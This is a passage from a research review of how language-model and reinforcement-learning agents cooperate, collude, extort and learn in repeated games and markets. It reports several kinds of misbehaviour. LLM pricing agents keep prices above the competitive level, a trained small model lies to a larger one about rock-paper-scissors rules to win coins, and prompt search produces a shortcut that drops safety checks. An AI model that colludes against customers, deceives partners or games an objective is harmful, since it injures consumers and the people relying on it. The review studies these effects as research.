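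Claude's two reactions in the mixed team fit this difference. It kept cleaning when its partners didn't clean, but stopped sparing apples when its partners ate them all. Guo and colleagues treat the continued cleaning as costly cooperation, because Claude earned less than in a team of its copies. But its incentive to clean depends on what it would have earned by stopping among those same partners, which they didn't measure and which might have been even less. The payoff curves also come from a single model, so Claude's incentives could be different.

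Every orchard was empty before the end of the first trial, so notes carried over between trials can't have caused the collapse. Memory could have affected how the collapse and the cleaning changed from trial to trial, but those trends are uncertain because each model had only three runs per game.

An experiment without memory would help to separate these explanations. Guo and colleagues ran none, but their program already stores the rule evidence, the trial summaries and the agents' notes separately, so an experimenter could compare three versions:

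1. **Delete everything between trials.** Later trials should then look like the first, apart from chance. If cleaning still became concentrated in fewer agents, something other than memory would be responsible.
2. **Keep only the evidence about rules.** Agents would still know their tools and could clean quickly from the start. If cleaning then became concentrated in fewer agents, skill alone might explain it, because a skilled team needs fewer cleaners.
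3. **Keep everything.** If free-riding and early stripping appeared only here, the likely cause would be what the agents remembered and concluded about each other.

Even in the first version, agents would still see their latest steps and their neighbours within a trial, so some adaptation would remain. The notes need a separate test, since an agent's stated reason for eating fast may not be the cause of its behaviour. Giving first-trial Claude agents the notes from a fifth trial would show whether the notes alone make the orchard run out sooner.

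### High prices from two kinds of agent

Research on pricing offers the most direct comparison of a trained learner and a frozen language model in similar games. Two firms repeatedly set prices, and customers tend to buy more from the cheaper one. In a single round, each firm gains by undercutting the other until prices reach a competitive level, where neither gains by raising its price alone. Prices well above this level benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

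*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) showed that two Q-learners can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) built on that setting with language models as the price-setters, and the models also ended up with high prices. The prompt asked each model to maximise long-term profit. It didn't mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars, or tell the model that its competitor was a program. The models saw past prices and their own sales but not the demand formula. A later version of the paper reports that the result still holds with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

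#### Rounds needed

Fish and colleagues report that language models reach high prices quickly, whereas Q-learners need long and costly training. Q-learners take so long because they have many values to estimate. If two firms each choose from 15 prices and remember only the last round, there are 225 possible last rounds, and each firm must learn an estimate for every price after each of them, or 3,375 in total. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners could need about a million rounds to learn only eight estimates. A language model starts with some knowledge of prices and competition, though Fish and colleagues don't know which part of its training makes it reluctant to cut prices.

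#### Mechanism

The pricing of both the Q-learners and the language models resembles reward and punishment. When a competitor cuts its price, the agent also charges less for several rounds, and the punishment gradually weakens. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in Q-learners after enough training, and Fish and colleagues found that their language models' prices were consistent with it.

A Q-learner does not represent price wars and only learns a low value estimate for a low price, whereas the language models wrote about price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues stopped a game, replaced the model's latest reasoning with a passage from another game that advised avoiding price wars, and let the game continue. Prices were then substantially higher, and inserting passages about undercutting lowered them. This is strong evidence that the text in the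 context affects prices, and the same method would suit the notes in *OpenSocialJax*.

#### Sensitivity to the prompt

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions that differed in only a few lines. One repeated the focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's.

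Neither version changed the market or the weights, so this result is neither an incentive finding nor a learning finding in the usual sense. Wording can't affect a Q-learner, but small differences in its exploration rule can change the result, as Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*.

#### Patience and the number of sellers

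Keppo and colleagues used the open-source reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the sellers' incentives. They set each seller's patience by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. This changes only the seller's preference, unlike a change to a learner's discount factor. The table gives average prices relative to the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
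|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

More patient agents set higher prices, just as patience makes cooperation possible in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Calvano and colleagues also found that Q-learners colluded less when their discount factors were lower, so this effect of incentives holds for both language models and Q-learners. However, Fish and colleagues report that prices stayed high when agents were instructed to discount the future. Their result is compatible with the effect of patience if the instruction left enough weight on later profits, but a direct comparison would have to use the same wording and market.

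Prices changed less consistently with the number of sellers, rising with a third and falling with a fourth and fifth. More sellers generally make undercutting more tempting, which fits the fall but not the initial rise. Adding a seller also changes the payoffs, so these results, like those from the public goods games, can't separate the effect of group size from that of incentives.

#### Similar prices from different processes

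A remedy that works for one kind of agent may not work for the other, even though both reach the same outcome. Banchio and Mantegazza ended cycles of cooperation between memoryless Q-learners by making them update all their estimates at the same speed. A frozen language model has no such setting, but the wording of its instructions matters. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A regulator who tested only the final prices would miss this difference between the agents.

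When Keppo and colleagues matched a patient language model with a Q-learner, no pair reached lasting collusion within 1,000 rounds. Prices averaged 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% if it was still adapting. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner couldn't interpret the price signals the language model used to invite cooperation.

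## What happens when the weights or the mix of models change

A language model's weights stay fixed during a game, but developers can train it further between games and users can replace it with another model. Either way, earlier payoffs can influence how agents play later, so the effects of learning that don't apply to a frozen model could return.

### Learners that anticipate each other's updates

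In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent received −1 if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator −3. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The discount factor was 0.96, and grim trigger can sustain cooperation with these payoffs at 0.5 or above. Pairs of ordinary learners still ended up defecting, with an average reward of −1.98 a round.

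An ordinary ("naive") learner adjusts its strategy in whatever direction most increases its return against the partner's current strategy. The method of Foerster and colleagues, called LOLA, also takes into account how the partner is about to learn:

change in strategy = δ × (effect on own return now) + δ × η × (effect on own return through the partner's next update)

Here δ is the agent's own step size and η is the partner's. The second term favours reciprocity. An agent that returns cooperation makes cooperation more profitable for its partner, whose next update then moves towards cooperating. A naive learner ignores this benefit because it treats the partner as fixed.

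LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. The table gives average rewards when the two kinds of learner play each other.

| Pair | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

A LOLA learner earns more than its naive partner, but the naive partner also does better than it would against another naive learner. In the gridworld game Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, whereas naive learners took coins of any colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate their partner's strategy from its behaviour.

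LOLA's extra term is zero if η is zero, so an agent gains nothing from trying to shape the weight updates of a frozen partner. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when two LOLA agents meet, since each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. The computation LOLA needs also grows with the square of the number of weights, which makes it impractical for language models.

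### Sequence models that adapt during a game

A frozen partner can still adapt during a game, and another agent can learn to exploit the way it adapts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The models choose each move from the whole history of the game. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so R = 1, P = 0, S = −1 and T = 2.

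Each agent played half of its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies defined by five random probabilities, like those in the LOLA experiment. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had. The researchers used both a standard actor-critic algorithm and their own method, in which the network predicts how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. With either method, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

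To find out why, the researchers built up the training in stages:

1. **Adapting to a partner.** They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy from the history and move towards the best response within a single game.
2. **Extorting the adapter.** They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to make its partner cooperate while taking a larger share of the reward for itself.
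3. **Matching two extorters.** They then trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change from game to game.
4. **Combining the conditions.** In the full experiment, the fixed partners keep agents adapting within games, which leaves them open to extortion by the other learners. The resulting pressure on both sides leads to cooperation.

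A simple extortion strategy shows how the second stage can work. Suppose an extorter cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner loses 1 each time it cooperates and gains 1.6 on average in the next round, so it does best by always cooperating. The partner then earns 0.6 a round and the extorter earns 1.2, compared with 1 each under mutual cooperation. In the experiment, the actor-critic extorter earned about 1.25 a round, and the one trained with the researchers' own method earned about 0.9.

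If two agents follow the 80% rule and both begin by cooperating, cooperation dies out, and each earns a total of about 5 points over a long game. If one of them starts returning every act of cooperation, its total rises to about 8 and its partner's to about 11. The more generous agent gains because its partner returns cooperation more than half the time. The trained networks had more complicated strategies, but the example shows how two selfish extorters can both gain by becoming more cooperative.

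#### Conditions that ended in defection

Weis and colleagues removed two parts of the training separately, and the agents ended up defecting both times. In one test, they told each agent at the start which opponent it faced, either a learner or a specific fixed strategy, so it no longer had to infer this from the history. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so agents played only against another learner. For their own method, they also replaced the initial training data with games of random moves, so this second test changed two things at once.

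Cooperation depended on which partners the agents trained with and on what they knew about those partners. The payoffs were the same throughout, so this is a finding about learning. When two actor-critic extorters trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later fell back into defection.

#### Small networks and language models

These networks were tiny, with 128 hidden units, and learned only this game. Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could lead language models to cooperate, since they also adapt in context and train on varied data, but the paper did not test this. A pretrained model has tendencies from its training and may not adapt towards its best response. Qwen did not do so in the shared-risk game.

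Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, which they considered adequate for networks this small. Affonso found that some language models defect as soon as it is clear that no rounds remain, so a known ending might undo the cooperation.

### Reinforcement learning in language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* tests directly how learning against other agents changes a pretrained model. The researchers trained small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds:

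- a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5, with the options labelled A and B
- Split No-Comm, in which players divide hats, books and balls that may be worth more to one of them
- Trust-and-Split, in which players exchange messages and then divide ten coins

In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins, and each sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Both players send a message and then ask for a number of coins. If their requests total more than ten, they share the coins in proportion to those requests.

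If both players are honest and leave all the coins to the one who values them more, each earns an average of 50 a round. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins and averages 27.5. A player who always asks for all ten against an honest cooperator averages 52.5, and the cooperator averages 25. Greed and fear are therefore both only 2.5, while mutual cooperation earns each player 22.5 more than mutual defection. With these payoffs, grim trigger could sustain cooperation in an endless game at any discount factor of 0.1 or more.

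#### The ordinary update

The researchers first trained each model on its own rewards while it played copies of itself. Every model family ended up greedy in every game, even the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the models had started with rewards above the level of mutual defection. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly improved before they collapsed, much like Perolat and colleagues' apple gatherers, whose harvest collapsed as they became better at harvesting. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents reported their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

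The incentives in all three games favour taking more in any single round. But repeated play makes reciprocity possible, and the researchers got very different results by changing only the learning method.

#### Advantage Alignment

Their alternative, Advantage Alignment, is a simpler way to take the other player's learning into account. An action's advantage is how much better things turned out after it than they did on average. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the agent's own advantage. The new rule adds a term:

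credit for an action = own advantage + β × γ × (partner's advantage) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

The discounted sum of the agent's past advantages is positive if the agent has been doing well, so actions that help the partner get extra credit. If the agent has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and actions that hurt the partner get extra credit. For instance, suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and the sum is 1.8. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values used in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 1.43, so training reinforces cooperation. If the sum were −1.8, the credit would be −3.43, and training would discourage cooperation.

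The algorithm needs the partner's advantages during training, but the finished agent needs only what an ordinary player sees. The agents also played half of their training games against earlier versions of themselves.

The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B. The "greedy" agents learned from their own rewards, and the "cooperative" agents learned from the two players' combined reward.

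| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones, but they took advantage of unconditional cooperators. When the researchers set β to zero and kept the rest of the method, the rewards of agents playing each other fell to about the greedy level in all three games, from 2.96 to 1.0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 111 to 83 in Split No-Comm and from 41 to 29 in Trust-and-Split. Removing the earlier versions from the training partners caused a similar drop in Split No-Comm but made little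 difference in the other two games. The learning rule and the training partners therefore affected the outcome even though the payoffs stayed the same.

The method failed in two of eight runs, which became greedy. All three Trust-and-Split runs that used the Qwen settings on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The experiments included only two players at a time, so they don't show whether the method would help a larger group share a resource.

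#### Training against a frozen opponent

The researchers also trained a small Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. The same training against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result, but in only one run.

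Training one agent against a frozen one is an extreme case of unequal learning speeds. In the earlier worked example, a difference in learning rates was enough to end cooperation between two Q-learners. But frozen weights alone do not make an agent easy to exploit. A new agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because the frozen agent retaliated against defection.

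*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studies the case where both sides can learn. Its language-model agents steered other learners towards outcomes that favoured themselves in repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies and Chicken, and towards outcomes that benefited both sides in the Stag Hunt and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* had noted earlier in 2025 that nobody had really transferred opponent-shaping to language models, which is no longer entirely true.

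### Training without other learners

Training can change how a model cooperates even if the training never involves another agent. Developers usually start with a base model that has learned to predict text, train it to imitate good answers, and then optimise it for preferences or rewards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages for seven model families with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. Copies of each model played social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

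Averaged over six two-option games, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after imitation training and 11 points after the final stage. Cooperation rose with the longer history in five of the seven base models. Most of the change in the effect of history came with imitation training. By contrast, agents in the gridworld experiments of Leibo and colleagues defected less when they had more stored experience.

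Training also made cooperation depend more on payoffs. The table gives cooperation rates in a public goods game with forty visible rounds. The return is the amount a player gets back for each unit it contributes.

| Stage | Cooperation at a return of 0.8 | Cooperation at a return of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Imitation training | 43.2% | 33.7% |
| Preference or reward training | 42.2% | 31.4% |

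When contributing became more expensive, the trained models cooperated less, while the base models hardly responded. Findings about incentives may therefore apply better to trained models, at least in the direction of the effect. However, the models at each stage played copies of themselves, so both the player and its partners differ between stages.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) also changed weights, but he didn't reward agents for their payoffs against other learners. In his game, each agent faces a choice with a hidden unsafe option. Only another agent can reveal it, by paying a cost and giving up a reward. He trained some models to imitate a scripted sequence of checking, warning and choosing, rewarded some for matching target actions, and used both methods on others.

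Imitation raised the success rate of teams of SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, from 0.9% to 64.7%, while reward training alone left it almost unchanged. The reward favoured a known correct action, so the experiment cannot show whether selfish agents that learn together would stop helping each other.

Malenfant's tests of the models before this training are more relevant to incentives. He fixed the partner's behaviour and varied the cost of checking and the share of the team's reward that went to the agent. Checking benefits the agent only if its share is above 0.35 plus the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was 0.05 below this threshold and always checked when it was 0.05 above. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 14.8% of cases just below the threshold and in all cases just above.

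Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, even though it always correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff. In some of its written explanations, it put preventing harm to the other agent first. These results add to the evidence that some frozen models closely follow clearly stated incentives, while others understand them but choose differently.

### Replacing one model with another

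If users drop models that earn little and adopt ones that earn more, the population can change without any further training. A simple model of this is:

new share of users ∝ old share × exp(s × average payoff)

where s measures how strongly users respond to payoffs. This is the averaged learning rule for memoryless Boltzmann learners with its exploration term removed, except that the shares now belong to models instead of actions.

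Suppose half the users in a large population have a model that always cooperates and half have one that always defects. The models meet at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, where defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, whatever the mix. With s = 0.5, only 0.7% of users still have the cooperative model after ten rounds of switching. The population has shifted toward defection, as it could if the models were learning, although no model's weights have changed.

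Selection also differs from individual learning because users compare models with one another. A learner has no reason to repeat an action that lowers its own payoff, but a model that lowers its own payoff can still spread if it lowers its rivals' payoffs more, as Qwen did in the small populations that Huynh and colleagues studied.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, used selection as an idealised model of companies releasing new versions of their models. Agents played a repeated donation game for ten generations. After each generation, the top half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those using GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those using Gemini 1.5. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish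 free-riders. These are all old models, but the results show that the same selection rule can increase cooperation with one model and reduce it with another.

Selection may not have caused all of these changes, because new agents may tend to write more or less cooperative strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents survive. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this with a comparison group that has no selection. It also tests selection on system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, without telling the agents the rules of their market, so they cannot work out a winning strategy from the rules in advance.

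*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulates selection among strategies that newer models wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A bias towards cooperation persisted in a population of 12, whereas Willis and colleagues found that newer models led to worse outcomes in much larger populations. The reason for the difference is unclear. The studies used different selection rules as well as different population sizes, so a useful next test would change only one of these.

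### Prompts that improve with experience

Developers can also keep the weights fixed and search for better prompts. Malenfant did this with GEPA, in which the model reviews scored examples of its own play and proposes new prompts. The score combined individual rewards and team success, minus a penalty for checking.

With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of opportunities in which agents checked for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on a shortcut. The unsafe option in the training games always had the highest visible value, so agents could avoid it without help.

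Malenfant then changed the game but kept the optimised prompts. Their success rate fell to 12.5% when the visible value no longer predicted which option was unsafe, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. The original prompt succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions. Prompt search had produced something like a learning effect even though the weights were frozen, because the agents' experience during the search made them do worse.

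As a remedy, Malenfant proposes CREDIT, which tests each prompt on sets of games that look identical but have different hidden unsafe options, so no shortcut based on visible values can succeed in all of them. The method also credits an agent for checking only if checking improves the result enough to justify it. In five models, it produced prompts that kept the agents checking when the pattern changed. The open models still had trouble using the warnings they received.

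### Weight updates after deployment

Agents could also keep training while they work. Mirtaheri and colleagues put past attempts in Qwen3.5-9B's prompt and also trained a small set of additional weights between attempts, leaving the original weights unchanged. Adding reinforcement learning to the best method of using past attempts raised success only from 49.4% to 51.6%. The training also restored some of the inspection and checking that the model had skipped when it relied only on past attempts.

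More checking might help an agent notice that a partner has changed its strategy. But if the partners also update their weights, non-stationarity returns. Foerster and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example of such updates. Developers collect data from a whole fleet, train on it, and release a new version, so each car's behaviour is fixed on the road but can change with every release.

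Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a single agent on tasks without partners, so their results don't show whether cooperation would survive such updates. The table lists which findings about learning could apply again under each kind of change.

| Change | Findings that could return | Evidence with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents train against each other | Drift into defection; dependence on the mix of training partners | Drift occurred in three games; the effect of mixing fixed and learning partners is known only for small networks |
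| One agent trains and the other stays frozen | A faster learner exploits a slower one | GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano were exploitable, but a frozen reciprocal agent was not |
| Users replace models | Effects of learning speed, now as the speed of switching, and of exploration, now as trying new models | Simulated selection changes cooperation, with results that depend on the models and population |
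| Developers optimise prompts | Errors in assigning credit to actions | Prompt search replaced helping with a shortcut in one team game |
| Agents update weights at work | Non-stationarity, unequal learning speeds and exploration | Mirtaheri and colleagues tested one agent without partners |

The effects of learning rates and exploration remain largely untested in language models that train against each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* used the same learning rate in all three games and always sampled text at a temperature of 1. An experiment could keep the starting model and game fixed and vary the learning rate and temperature separately. It could also give two partners different learning rates, as in the worked example with Q-learners.

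Such an experiment should also run well past the point where cooperation first looks stable, because Goll and colleagues' Q-learners cooperated for a long time before their cooperation collapsed. It is an open question whether pretrained language models can also cooperate for a long time and then stop.
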